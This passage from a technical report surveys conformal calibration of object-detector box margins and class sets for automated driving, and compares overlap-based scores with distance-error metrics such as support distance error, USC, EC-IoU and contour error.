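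Their box-wise calibration uses the matched pairs. Their image-wise calibration uses no pairs: it takes all the labelled signals in an image together and asks how well the enlarged boxes, as a group, cover them. They tried three image-wise requirements:

- In 90% of images, the boxes wholly cover at least 75% of the signals.
- On average over images, the boxes fail to cover at most 10% of the signals completely (box recall).
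- On average over images, the boxes leave out at most 10% of the signals' area (pixel recall).

"Stretch" measures the size of the correction as the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original area. A stretch of 2 means a box about twice as wide and twice as tall. The table gives the results for additive margins, using the maximum score in the box-wise column. Average precision here uses an IoU cut-off of 0.3.

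| Detector | Average precision | Box-wise | 75% of signals | Box recall | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 0.23 | 1.35 | none | none | none |
| DETR, pretrained | 0.29 | 1.81 | none | none | none |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 0.45 | 1.53 | 9.83 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 0.36 | 1.33 | 25.96 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 1.61 | 7.74 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

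The fine-tuned YOLOv5m has the best box-wise stretch of the five detectors, 1.33. Andéol and colleagues explain that it predicts far fewer boxes than DiffusionDet, and that those boxes are accurate. Its image-wise stretch is about 26, by far the largest in the table. Someone who chose a detector by its box-wise stretch would therefore pick the one that needs the most correction when missed signals are counted.

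A stretch of that size has little practical use. With multiplicative margins the figure is slightly lower, 22.75, but that still turns a box 20 pixels wide and 40 tall into one 455 pixels wide and 910 tall, in images that are only 720 pixels tall. Such a box contains the missed signal because it covers much of the scene, so it doesn't help the train locate the signal.

The last two columns help distinguish missed signals from inaccurate boxes. For DiffusionDet, the stretch falls from 3.22 to 1.56 when the requirement changes from covering whole signals to covering area, which suggests that many of its boxes cut off only a small part. For the fine-tuned YOLOv5m, it barely falls, from 13.06 to 12.25. Tolerating small cuts does not help when a signal is far from every predicted box, because all of its area is left uncovered.

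For the pretrained YOLOv5m and DETR, no margin reaches the target. If an image contains a signal but the detector draws no box, there is nothing to enlarge, so the loss stays at 1 whatever the margin. With 1,914 calibration images and α = 10%, the conformal risk control formula allows at most 190 such images, and both detectors must have exceeded that number. Yet their box-wise results look good, with enlarged boxes covering 93% of matched signals for the pretrained YOLOv5m and 99% for DETR.

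The 99% coverage is a little odd, since conformal coverage should be close to its 90% target. Andéol and colleagues attribute excess coverage to the Bonferroni correction, but the maximum score does not use that correction. The matched boxes in the two sets may have differed in difficulty, or there may have been few of them. The image-wise results were closer to their targets, although the fine-tuned DETR slightly missed them, with 87% coverage and 12% risk.

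Image-wise margins can also jump. At one error level, the system may be allowed to leave a distant signal uncovered, but at a slightly stricter level the margin has to grow until the nearest predicted box covers it. The 75% requirement is especially prone to this because images in the dataset contain about one signal on average, and with three signals or fewer, covering at least 75% means covering all of them.

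### Calibrating the confidence threshold

The railway study fixed the confidence threshold at 0.3 in advance, and some detectors then produced too few boxes for any margin to work. In later work, Andéol and colleagues calibrate the threshold too. Their method, sequential conformal risk control, sets three parameters:

- λ_cnf determines how many boxes to keep: those with a confidence of at least 1 − λ_cnf.
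- λ_loc is the margin around each remaining box.
- λ_cls determines how many classes to list for each box.

The method sets λ_cnf first. For each candidate value, it computes three average losses on the calibration images: a loss for keeping too few boxes, the localization loss with the widest possible margin, and the classification loss with the longest possible list of classes. It picks the smallest λ_cnf for which the largest average meets the target α_cnf. The method uses the most generous localization and classification settings to check whether the remaining boxes could be good enough. If even the widest margin would fail, it keeps more boxes.

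It then sets λ_loc and λ_cls separately, each with its own target. This step reuses the calibration images that were used to choose λ_cnf, which would normally undermine the guarantee. The method therefore computes λ_cnf twice. The version for new images adds the worst possible loss for the unseen example. The version for calibrating the margins omits this term, so it keeps the same number of boxes or fewer. Calibrating with fewer boxes makes the losses larger and the margins wider, which compensates for reusing the images.

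If the targets for localization and classification each limit the expected loss to 5%, the expected value of the larger loss is at most 10%, because the larger of two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. This holds even if the two kinds of error are not independent.

Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, using 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They used the DETR detector and set targets of 2% for confidence and 5% each for localization and classification. The measured joint risk stayed at or just below 10% in the main comparison. The detector kept 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the confidence loss.

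A low threshold keeps many false detections, and none of the losses penalizes them. In one image, DETR labelled the moon as a kite, but the result still counted as a success because the real objects had boxes around them. Andéol and colleagues could not simply add a loss for false detections, because such a loss does not fall steadily as the sets grow.

### Averages over objects and over images

The developer also has to choose whether to average over objects or images. An object-level guarantee treats each labelled object as one example, while an image-level guarantee treats each image, with all its objects, as one example. Suppose nine images contain one pedestrian each, all covered, and a tenth contains a group of eleven, all missed. Average coverage per image is 90%, which meets a target of at most 10% missed, but only 9 of the 20 pedestrians, or 45%, are covered.

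Andéol and colleagues use the image level, partly because it requires a weaker statistical assumption. Object-level calibration implicitly treats the objects in one image as independent, but fog or glare can hide all eleven pedestrians at once. The image level also lets a developer define a stricter loss, equal to 1 whenever any object in the image is uncovered. In the example, this loss would still average 10%, because all the failures are in one image. The average would be higher if the eleven missed pedestrians were spread over several images. For a vehicle, the stricter loss better reflects the risk, because one uncovered pedestrian can be enough for a collision.

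### Four ways to choose the nearest box

The COCO experiments have no IoU cut-off. Each labelled object gets the nearest remaining box, and several objects may share a box. The study compares four definitions of "nearest".

The generalized IoU distance extends ordinary IoU to boxes that do not overlap. For a labelled box A, a predicted box B and the smallest convex region E that encloses both, it is

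d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| + |E \ (A ∪ B)| / |E|

The last term is the share of E that neither box fills. If two boxes of equal height, each ten pixels wide, are side by side with a gap of ten pixels between them, the distance is 1 + 10/30, or 1.33. With a gap of 80 pixels, it is 1 + 80/100, or 1.8, although ordinary IoU is 0 in both cases.

The study's Hausdorff distance is the same as the additive maximum score, so it equals the margin that the predicted box would need. The class-based distance is 1 minus the probability that the detector assigns to the object's true class, regardless of the box's position. The mixed distance is a weighted sum of the two, with weights of 0.75 for Hausdorff and 0.25 for class.

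With DETR, a joint target of 10% and the best-performing losses for each distance, the results were:

| Matching distance | Stretch | Classes listed per box |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized IoU | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Hausdorff | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class-based | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixed | 1.40 | 8.7 |

Every row uses the same detector, images and error targets, and keeps the same number of boxes (26.4 per image). Hausdorff matching picks the box that needs the smallest margin, so the margins are small. But that box may belong to an object of another class, and the list of classes then has to grow until it includes the right one. Class-based matching gives shorter lists but larger margins, because the box most clearly labelled "person" may surround a different person across the street.

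Andéol and colleagues attribute the poor results for generalized IoU to its weak connection with the losses. Suppose a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide, one predicted box leaves out ten of those pixels, and another is three times too wide but contains the whole pedestrian. Generalized IoU matching selects the tighter box, which needs a margin to cover the pedestrian, while Hausdorff matching selects the wide box, which already does. This explains why generalized IoU does worse, but perhaps not why it does so much worse. A box that overlaps its label well should need only a modest margin, so a 29-fold stretch suggests that something else contributed.

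Matching by Hausdorff distance keeps margins small, but it can count a missed object as covered. For example, suppose a child is standing 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, with a bus behind her at 20 metres, and the detector finds the bus but misses the child. In the image, the child's labelled box lies entirely inside the predicted box of the bus, so the Hausdorff distance is zero or less, and she counts as covered under the localization loss without any margin. A planner that relies on the box would place an obstacle at 20 metres. Matching by the distance to each object's near edge would expose the error, but an image box does not include that distance.

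An IoU cut-off would instead have excluded the child from calibration, because her box is much smaller than the bus's. Neither rule counts her as an error. The classification step may count her as one, because the list of classes for a bus is unlikely to include "person" unless it is long. A similar pairing occurred in one COCO image, where the annotators had labelled a statue as a person and the matching rule assigned it the predicted box of a clock.

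### What each loss counts as an error

Andéol and colleagues offer two losses for the confidence step and three for localization. An invented scene with four pedestrians illustrates how they differ. The detector draws boxes that fully contain the first two pedestrians and a box that leaves out 10% of the third. It misses the fourth and draws a false box around a shop sign elsewhere in the image. Expanding the boxes by a margin can cover the rest of the third pedestrian without reaching the fourth.

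| Loss | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer boxes than objects (1 if so, otherwise 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall of boxes, as a share of objects | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 75% of objects wholly covered (1 if so, otherwise 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Share of objects not wholly covered | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average uncovered share of each object's area | 0.275 | 0.25 |

Both confidence losses only count boxes, so the box on the shop sign makes up for the missing pedestrian. Andéol and colleagues propose alternatives that require a box near each object, but they generally did not test them. They found location unnecessary at this step because, on COCO, their detectors' most confident boxes tended to lie near real objects. A detector that often puts boxes on shop signs could behave differently. The localization step can still make up for a badly placed box, but only by widening every margin.

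The 75% loss drops to zero while one pedestrian still has no box. With a target of 10%, up to a quarter of the objects may be uncovered in 90% of images, and all of them in the remaining 10%. The average uncovered share could then reach 0.9 × 25% + 10%, or 32.5%.

The area loss has the smallest margins, with a stretch of 1.06 in the main comparison, against 1.58 for the share of objects and 1.63 for the threshold version. Its margins are small because it treats very different failures as equal. A detector that leaves 10% of every pedestrian uncovered has the same average loss as one that covers nine out of ten pedestrians fully and misses the tenth. Leaving 10% of a pedestrian's width uncovered may be harmless if the planner keeps half a metre of clearance, but the planner cannot allow for a pedestrian the detector missed.

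### Combining a box-wise guarantee with a bound on misses

One argument for box-wise guarantees is that they isolate one source of error. Misses and inaccurate boxes have different remedies, such as a second sensor for misses and a margin for inaccurate boxes. If one very large image-wise margin has to cover both, a developer can't tell from it which is the problem. The developer could instead calibrate the margin on detected objects, bound the miss rate separately, and combine the two.

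The arithmetic works. If the detector finds an object with probability at least 1 − μ, and the enlarged box contains a found object with probability at least 1 − α, then

P(found and covered) = P(found) × P(covered | found) ≥ (1 − μ)(1 − α)

With μ = 20% and α = 10%, this gives the 72% from the earlier example. The formula holds without assuming independence, because the box-wise guarantee is already conditional on the object being found.

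This is an advantage over the similar product that Timans and colleagues use to combine class labels with boxes. Their localization guarantee is not conditional on the class set being right, so multiplying the two bounds requires independence. Ries and colleagues consider independence unlikely, because occlusion, distance and poor image quality make an object harder both to classify and to locate. They show that the product still holds if the two successes are uncorrelated or positively correlated, but they did not measure the correlation. It makes little difference here, because with miscoverage levels of 1% and 10%, the product gives a joint coverage bound of 89.1%, and adding the two risks gives a bound of 89% without any assumption about correlation.

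The weak point in a bound on misses is the definition of "found". The bounds on miss rate and on box margins must use the same matching rule, IoU cut-off and confidence threshold. Suppose 95 of 100 pedestrians overlap some box with an IoU of at least 0.1, but only 80 reach 0.5. A team that reports a 5% miss rate using the looser cut-off, and calibrates margins to 90% coverage using the stricter one, would claim 95% × 90%, or 85.5%. The guarantee supports only 80% × 90%, or 72%, because the 15 pedestrians in between are neither counted as misses nor used to calibrate the margins. Lowering the confidence threshold to reduce misses causes a similar problem, because it adds harder-to-locate objects on which the old margins were not calibrated.

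A useful bound on misses also takes a lot of data. If a detector misses none of n independent test objects, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than one object in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 objects with no misses.

A developer can also avoid the second bound by giving every missed object an infinite score and keeping it in the calibration set. With 100 objects and α = 10%, the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If the detector misses five objects, that score is still finite. Leaving out the missed objects would have made the threshold the 87th smallest of the remaining 95 scores, so including them widens the margin to make up for the misses. If the detector misses 20, the 91st score is infinite and no finite margin is valid, as with the two pretrained railway detectors. This version gives one number for all labelled objects,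 but it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from misses.

Adding radar lowers the miss rate when it finds pedestrians that the camera misses, but those detections have no camera box to enlarge. The calibrated margin does not account for the radar's position error, so the product formula does not apply until the developer calibrates that error too.

Repeated observation may help more, since a vehicle sees most obstacles in many frames. If a detector misses each pedestrian in 20% of frames and the misses are independent, it misses the same pedestrian in three consecutive frames 0.8% of the time. If it instead misses one in five pedestrians in every frame, because they wear dark clothes at night, the chance of three consecutive misses is still 20%. The miss rate per frame is the same in both cases, so the developer has to follow individual pedestrians through the video to know which case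 applies.

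## Overlap scores and errors in the distance to an object

The simplest way to score a predicted box against its label is 1 − IoU, which ignores the direction of the error. Suppose a car 4.5 metres long is stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, with its rear bumper 10 metres ahead. One detector places the car's box 0.5 metres too near and another places it 0.5 metres too far away. Seen from above, each box overlaps the label along 4 metres, and box and label together span 5 metres, so the IoU is 0.8 in both cases. The nearer box gives the planner a stopping distance of 9.5 metres, while the farther box gives it 10.5 metres, the last half metre of which is inside the car.

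In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) argue that underestimating the distance to an obstacle makes a vehicle drive less well but does not make it hit that obstacle, whereas overestimating the distance invalidates any safety decision based on it. They therefore call for a strict limit on the overestimate, so that a planner can always assume the worst error. They also note that a vehicle that keeps clear of a wall does not need to detect the cars hidden behind it.

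### How much distance error an IoU threshold allows

If the predicted box has the right size and heading but is shifted lengthwise by s, it shares a length of L − s with the label, and the two together span L + s. The score is then

1 − IoU = 1 − (L − s)/(L + s) = 2s/(L + s)

Requiring this to be at most q gives 2s ≤ q(L + s), and hence

**s ≤ Lq/(2 − q)**

At q = 0.2, the permitted shift is one ninth of the object's length. The error can be larger if the box is also the wrong size. A box that leaves out the nearest e metres of the object, and is otherwise correct, has an IoU of (L − e)/L, so e can be as large as qL. No box with the same IoU can overstate the gap by more, because it would overlap less of the object.

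| Object | Length | Permitted shift at q = 0.2 | Largest overstatement of the gap at q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.06 m | 0.10 m |
| Car | 4.5 m | 0.50 m | 0.90 m |
| Bus | 12 m | 1.33 m | 2.40 m |

A pedestrian box that is 10 centimetres off scores 0.33 and counts as a miss, while a bus box that is 1.3 metres off scores just under 0.2 and counts as covered. The tolerance also depends on which way the object faces. If the bus is crossing the road, its side faces the ego vehicle, so the relevant dimension is its width of about 2.5 metres. The box can then shift only 0.28 metres toward or away from the ego vehicle and still count as covered.

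The conformal guarantee still holds. At q = 0.2, the conformal set contains every box whose IoU with the predicted box is at least 0.8, and some of those boxes extend toward the ego vehicle by a quarter of the predicted length. To be safe for the whole set, a planner therefore has to leave an extra 1.1 metres behind a car and 3 metres behind a bus, even if the detector never misplaces a near edge by more than 20 centimetres. If the planner uses the predicted box without this margin, the rear of a bus can be 2.4 metres closer than predicted even when the conformal set covers the label.

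### Support distance error

The idea of scoring a detector by distance error instead of overlap comes from Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*. The researchers, from the driverless-car company Waymo and from Google, draw two lines through the centre of the ego vehicle, one along its heading and one at right angles to it. An object's lateral support distance is the shortest distance from its boundary to the heading line, which indicates how much room there is to pass. Its longitudinal support distance is the shortest distance from its boundary to the other line, which indicates how much room there is to stop. In each direction, the support distance error (SDE) is

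SDE = support distance of the true boundary − support distance of the predicted boundary

For the car ahead, the longitudinal error is +0.5 metres if the predicted box is half a metre too near and −0.5 metres if it is half a metre too far away. A negative error means that part of the object lies outside the predicted boundary on the side facing the ego vehicle. For simplicity, however, Deng and colleagues drop the sign by default and report the larger of the two absolute errors. They suggest that an application could set different limits for positive and negative errors.

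One test of whether IoU reflects collision risk used PV-RCNN, a detector that works from lidar (laser scanner) points, on the validation set of the Waymo Open Dataset. The test enlarged the ego vehicle's box by 80% and counted a collision whenever an object overlapped it, so these events are mostly close passes. The mean IoU was 0.903 when the detector and the ground truth both indicated a collision, and 0.904 when only one of them did. The mean SDE was 11.4 centimetres when they agreed and 16.2 centimetres when they disagreed.

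SDE was almost bound to do better than IoU because it measures boundary error, and whether a predicted box and the true object both touch the enlarged vehicle depends directly on where their near boundaries are. The finding that IoU made no difference is more surprising and more informative. The test also combines false alarms with missed collisions, so it does not show how well SDE identifies the dangerous errors.

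The choice of measure can also change which detector scores higher. By average precision with an IoU cut-off of 0.7, PV-RCNN beat a simpler detector, PointPillars, by 0.797 to 0.720. When Deng and colleagues instead required an SDE below 20 centimetres and gave nearby objects more weight, PointPillars scored slightly higher, by 0.817 to 0.808. The weighting alone does not explain the reversal, because PV-RCNN still scored higher when they applied the same weights to the IoU version.

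As the true boundary, the study uses lidar points on each object's surface, collected over every frame in which the object was visible. This made it possible to measure the labelled boxes as well. The table gives the mean SDE in centimetres:

| Distance | Labelled boxes | PV-RCNN boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 5.9 | 10.7 |
| 5–10 m | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 10–20 m | 9.4 | 14.0 |
| 20–40 m | 13.2 | 20.7 |

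The labels' error is more than half as large as the detector's at every distance. Much of it arises at the corners, because boxes don't follow a car's rounded shape. Even if a prediction matches its label perfectly, the distance to the bodywork can therefore be off by several centimetres. The error is on the safe side when a box corner extends past the bodywork, but not when a label cuts off a bumper. Which is more common depends partly on the annotation rules. Deng and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with polygons fitted to the lidar points, which lowered its mean error from 20.7 to 15.2 centimetres at 20 to 40 metres.

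### Uncompromising spatial constraints

Surface points are not always available, so *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defines a safety requirement for ordinary three-dimensional boxes. Its uncompromising spatial constraints, which it checks in two views, require the predicted box P to cover the labelled box G completely as seen from the ego vehicle.

In the perspective view, which is what a camera would see, the predicted box must enclose the labelled one. The degree of enclosure is the intersection over ground truth:

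IoGT = |P ∩ G| / |G|

Unlike IoU, this ratio does not fall when the predicted box is too large. But enclosure in the image does not rule out a large box that is too far away, like the bus behind the undetected child in the matching example. The researchers therefore add a condition in the bird's-eye view. The predicted box's closest point must be no farther away than the label's, and the sides of the two boxes that face the ego vehicle must not cross. To grade violations, they compare the distances of three points on each box: the closest point and the leftmost and rightmost visible corners. If gᵢ is the distance to a point on the label and pᵢ the distance to its counterpart on the prediction, the average distance ratio is the geometric mean

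ADR = (∏ gᵢ / max(pᵢ, gᵢ))^(1/3)

The overall score is USC = IoGT × ADR. For the car with its bumper 10 metres ahead, a box half a metre too near scores 1 on both factors. A box half a metre too far away has an ADR of about 0.95. It also looks about 5% smaller in each dimension, so its IoGT is about 0.91 and its USC is about 0.86.

The score cannot rise above 1, so it does not distinguish between a box that is half a metre too near and one that is five metres too near. It also applies only to matched pairs of boxes. To account for missed objects and false detections, Liao and colleagues average it with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), the standard metric of a public driving dataset, and call the result NDS-USC. Half of NDS is mean average precision, and the other half comes from errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed.

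### Ego-centric IoU

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, keep the overlap formula but give more weight to the parts of the label that are closer to the ego vehicle. If ρ is the distance from the ego vehicle, a point (x, y) in the labelled box has the weight

ω(x, y) = (ρ(centre of G) / ρ(x, y))^α

In this formula α controls the strength of the weighting and has nothing to do with the miscoverage level. Writing W for area weighted by ω, the ego-centric IoU is

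EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / (W(G) + |P| − |P ∩ G|)

With α = 0, this is ordinary IoU. With α = 2, and ignoring the car's width, the box half a metre too near scores 0.83 and the one half a metre too far scores 0.76. The difference shrinks with distance, because the near and far ends of a distant car are almost equally far from the ego vehicle. If the bumper is 40 metres ahead, the scores are 0.81 and 0.79.

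Unlike USC, EC-IoU reaches 1 only for a perfect prediction, so it can be used as a training objective without encouraging huge boxes. But as a conformal score, it would have much the same weakness as IoU. A threshold on 1 − EC-IoU limits the combined error in position, size and heading, and the distance error it permits grows with the object's length.

The study's results for trucks fit this pattern. On nuScenes, the four detectors tested had an average IoU of 0.68 to 0.75 for matched trucks, but an average EC-IoU of only 0.53 to 0.67. For cars, the two measures differed by at most 0.04. Liao and colleagues suggest that a truck's size makes it hard to cover fully from the ego vehicle's side, and they recommend enlarging the predicted boxes to compensate.

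### Evidence from collisions

A safety-oriented metric should predict collisions better than a general one. Liao and colleagues tested this for USC by connecting object detectors to an automatic emergency braking function in a closed-loop simulation, in which the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next. They then correlated each metric with the vehicle's collision rate:

| Metric | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
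|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| USC, averaged over classes | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

USC alone is barely better than NDS, which makes sense because it does not fall when the detector misses an object. Emergency braking is a favourable test for such a metric because braking depends heavily on the distance to whatever is ahead. The correlation also concerns the ranking of detectors, so a developer cannot infer a collision rate from a detector's score.

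Training experiments give more direct evidence. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, added an EC-IoU term to the training objective of SparseDrive, a model that learns detection, motion prediction and planning together. The collision rate on nuScenes, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2, and to 0.078% with α = 4, a reduction of nearly 30%. The usual detection metrics got slightly worse, so a developer who selected models by them would have rejected the one with fewer collisions. With α = 4, NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, and the ordinary IoU of matched boxes fell from 44.0% to 43.5%.

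The test compares planned paths with recorded traffic, so other road users do not react to the vehicle. Collisions are also rare in the test, and a reduction of 0.033 percentage points corresponds to few events. But both weightings lowered the collision rate, and the stronger one lowered it more.

The same study shows how IoU can hide a shift away from the ego vehicle. The researchers evaluated detectors at an intersection in Garching, Germany, where a vehicle can combine its own sensor data with data from roadside cameras and lidar. For lidar alone, adding the roadside data raised mean average precision from 57.0% to 67.5% when boxes were matched by IoU, but only from 55.1% to 55.8% when they were matched by EC-IoU with the same cut-offs. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to "box-pulling", a tendency of the model using roadside data to place objects slightly farther from the vehicle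 than they are. With cameras and lidar combined, most of the advantage remained under EC-IoU, with 68.4% for the model using roadside data and 60.9% for the one without it.

### Contour errors

In *Contour Errors*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2025) measure how far apart the two boxes are on the sides facing the ego vehicle. They select the corners of each box closest to the vehicle, three in the bird's-eye view or six in three dimensions. For each corner, they find the distance to the nearest point on the surface of the other box. The contour error is the largest of these distances across both boxes.

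The researchers intend contour error as a matching rule for early development, when there is no planner to test with. On nuScenes, they compared it with an IoU cut-off of 0.7. Among the pairs they matched by contour error, 47% of car pairs and 75% of pedestrian pairs passed the contour limit but failed the IoU cut-off. Fewer than 0.1% of pairs in either class passed only the IoU cut-off.

These percentages depend heavily on the limits for contour error, which were 0.5 metres for pedestrians, 2.5 for cars and 4 for trucks. Kaul and colleagues chose the limits to maximize a tracking score, capped according to object size. In one of their examples, a car 25 metres ahead fails the IoU cut-off in five frames in a row, although its contour error of 1.6 to 2.0 metres is within the limit for cars. They count this as a failure of IoU. That is reasonable for tracking the car over time, but a two-metre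 error would matter to a planner that had to stop behind it. They suggest stricter limits at close range, such as 1 metre within 10 metres, and leave closed-loop validation to future work.

Contour error also has no sign. It is designed to take the maximum in both directions so that boxes that are too large also count as errors. The contour error is 0.5 metres for both the car detected half a metre too near and the one detected half a metre too far away.

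### A one-sided score for the near edge

All these measures grade detectors, but a planner needs a number that it can subtract from a predicted distance. Conformal prediction can provide one if the score keeps the sign of the error. Let d be the distance from the ego vehicle to the labelled near edge of an object, and d̂ the predicted distance. The near-edge score is the overestimate:

s = d̂ − d

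This is the longitudinal SDE with its sign reversed. It also has the same form as Kim and Kim's score for tunnel walls. If q is the threshold calibrated at miscoverage level α, then for a new object

**P(d ≥ d̂ − q) ≥ 1 − α**

The planner can therefore treat every detected object as q metres nearer than predicted. This is a probabilistic version of the strict limit that Bansal and colleagues call for. No published study appears to have calibrated exactly this score for objects found by a detector. The score is constructed for this report, and the numerical examples below are invented.

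Related scores exist in robotics. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), on a robot that balances on a ball, uses the distance between the predicted and actual centres of a moving obstacle. That score does not depend on direction, so the robot must keep the same extra clearance on every side. *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (2024) uses a one-sided score, the smallest buffer that makes a predicted sphere contain the true one, but the spheres enclose the joints of the robot's own arm, not detected obstacles. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) enlarges a predicted ellipsoid until it contains the obstacle's true point cloud. Using the point cloud avoids the difference between a labelled box and the object's surface, but enlarging the ellipsoid also adds clearance on the far side, where the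 robot may not need it.

Suppose a detector's near-edge errors follow a normal distribution with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. At α = 5%, the one-sided threshold is 0.49 metres, and a threshold on the absolute error would be 0.59 metres. Both are the same for a bus and a car, whereas an IoU threshold of q = 0.2 would require an extra 3 metres behind the bus. At longer range, the one-sided margin only slightly reduces the speed from which the vehicle can stop in time. If it can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, it can stop within a 20-metre gap from at most 15.5 metres per second. Reducing the gap by 0.49 metres lowers that speed to 15.3 metres per second.

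The score also shows the error for the undetected child, who stood 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle with a bus behind her at 20 metres. If the matching rule can assign her only the bus's box, her near-edge score is 8 metres.

A single distance does not describe the whole side of an object. If a truck stands diagonally across the lane, the predicted box can have its nearest corner in the right place but be rotated by the wrong angle. The near-edge score is then zero, yet the other end of the truck's side may be two metres closer than predicted. Liao and colleagues added the condition on crossing sides to USC for this reason. A stricter conformal score would compare the predicted and labelled distances in every direction in which the label is visible, and keep the largest overestimate. But if the predicted box is slightly too narrow, it has no distance in some of those directions, and the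 score is infinite. Taking the larger of the longitudinal and lateral overestimates is more practical. This still does not cover every point on the truck, but it also limits how far a cyclist beside the lane can be from the predicted edge.

A single threshold for all distances would also probably cover nearby objects more often than intended and distant ones less often. In the results for PV-RCNN, the mean error was about twice as large at 20 to 40 metres as within 5 metres. A developer could instead calibrate separately for several ranges of predicted distance, which is available while driving.

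Like the one-sided margins, the near-edge score does not penalize a box for extending too far in the safe direction, so engineers have to limit false braking separately. They also still have to give missed objects an infinite score or a separate bound.

### Scores that depend on the vehicle's path

An object's near edge depends on where the ego vehicle is and where it is going. If the vehicle turns left at a junction, the corner of a parked van closest to its path may not be the same as if it drives straight on. SDE accounts for this by measuring distances from later positions on the vehicle's trajectory, after moving the predicted box along with the object. A common objection to such measures is that the same detector can get a different score when the planner changes.

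An earlier planner-centric metric compares what a trained planner does when given the detected objects with what it does when given the true ones. Deng and colleagues object that its value depends on the planner's design and training data and has no obvious physical meaning. SDE gives an error in metres and needs no trained planner, but it does need a path. By default, the researchers use the path that the recorded vehicle drove, but they also allow any other set of trajectories. The result is reproducible, although it applies only to the trajectories used.

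Another reply is to assume a simple path, as Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023) do in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*. They assume that the ego vehicle and every object keep their current velocities, then calculate each object's current distance, how close it will come and when. They give more weight to objects that are likely to interfere with the vehicle. When they compared nine detectors on nuScenes, the best by the standard ranking were often not the best by their measures.

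The constant-velocity assumption can badly underrate some hazards. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead is standing 3 metres to the side of its path. The calculated closest approach is 3 metres, in 2 seconds. If the pedestrian starts walking toward the path at 1.5 metres per second, the closest approach drops to zero, still in 2 seconds. The weight given to a detection error therefore changes as soon as the pedestrian moves, although the detector should have found the person before that.

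USC, EC-IoU and contour error use only the vehicle's current position, so they stay the same whichever planner the developer installs. However, they treat a car in the vehicle's lane and a car at the same distance in a side street as equally important.

There is little evidence that a closer link to the planner makes a metric better at predicting collisions. Liao and colleagues cite a validation study in which collision rates correlated better with NDS, which ignores the vehicle's path, than with the planner-centric metric. Ceccarelli and Montecchi write that there is little evidence so far that singling out the most relevant objects makes driving safer. The SparseDrive result supports giving more weight to the near side of objects, but it does not show whether a closer link to the planner helps, because EC-IoU depends on position and not on the path.

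Path dependence also affects the conformal guarantee. If developers calibrate lateral errors along paths driven by people, and the vehicle's planner then passes parked cars more closely or changes lanes earlier, different edges become relevant and their errors may be larger. The calibration scores and the new scores are no longer exchangeable, for much the same reason as in the experiments with chairs. Developers could recalibrate after every change to the planner, or they could score each scene by the largest overestimate over a fixed set of possible paths, as Dixit and colleagues did with robot positions. The threshold would then hold for any planner that keeps to those paths, but it would be larger than a threshold calibrated for one path.

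## Class labels and sets of possible classes

How an object may move depends largely on its class, such as "car", "bicycle" or "person". When the class is uncertain, the conformal set can include several classes.

### Sets from softmax values

A classifier's last step is usually the softmax function, which converts the network's raw outputs into positive numbers, one per class, that add up to 1. These numbers look like probabilities but may not match real frequencies. For example, a network can give "car" a value of 0.99 for each of a hundred objects when ten of them are trucks.

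The simplest conformal score is 1 − π̂, where π̂ is the softmax value of the labelled class. If calibration gives a threshold q, the set contains every class with a softmax value of at least 1 − q. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) instead sort the classes from most to least probable and use the running total of softmax values down to the labelled class as the score. For a new object, APS adds classes in that order until the total reaches a threshold calibrated for this score.

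Suppose a detector gives an object 0.60 for car, 0.25 for truck, 0.10 for bus and 0.05 for person. With q = 0.8, the simple method lists car and truck, the only classes that reach 0.2. With a cumulative threshold of 0.9, APS also lists bus, because car and truck add up to only 0.85.

APS tends to include improbable classes, so a regularized version (RAPS) adds a penalty to the score for every class beyond a certain rank. On the KITTI driving data at α = 1%, Ries and colleagues found that APS listed 3.46 classes per object on average and RAPS listed 1.77. Both covered more than 99.8% of the labels. The detector's top-ranked class was correct more than 99% of the time, so even the RAPS lists were longer than the 99% coverage target required.

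Calibration matters because softmax values can be misleading. Timans and colleagues also built sets directly from the uncalibrated values, adding classes until the total reached 99%. When they rescaled the outputs to make the detector overconfident, these sets fell short of 99% coverage, and when they made it underconfident, the sets grew towards all 80 classes. Sets with calibrated thresholds kept their coverage in both cases.

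### Coverage for each class

Average coverage can be high even when a system fails completely on a rare class. If pedestrians make up 2% of the labelled objects, a system that never lists "person" for a pedestrian but always lists the right class for everything else has 98% coverage. Calibration at 95% does not rule this out. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration objects, including 20 pedestrians, and the pedestrians have the 20 highest scores. The threshold is the 951st smallest score, so all 20 pedestrians score above it and their sets omit "person".

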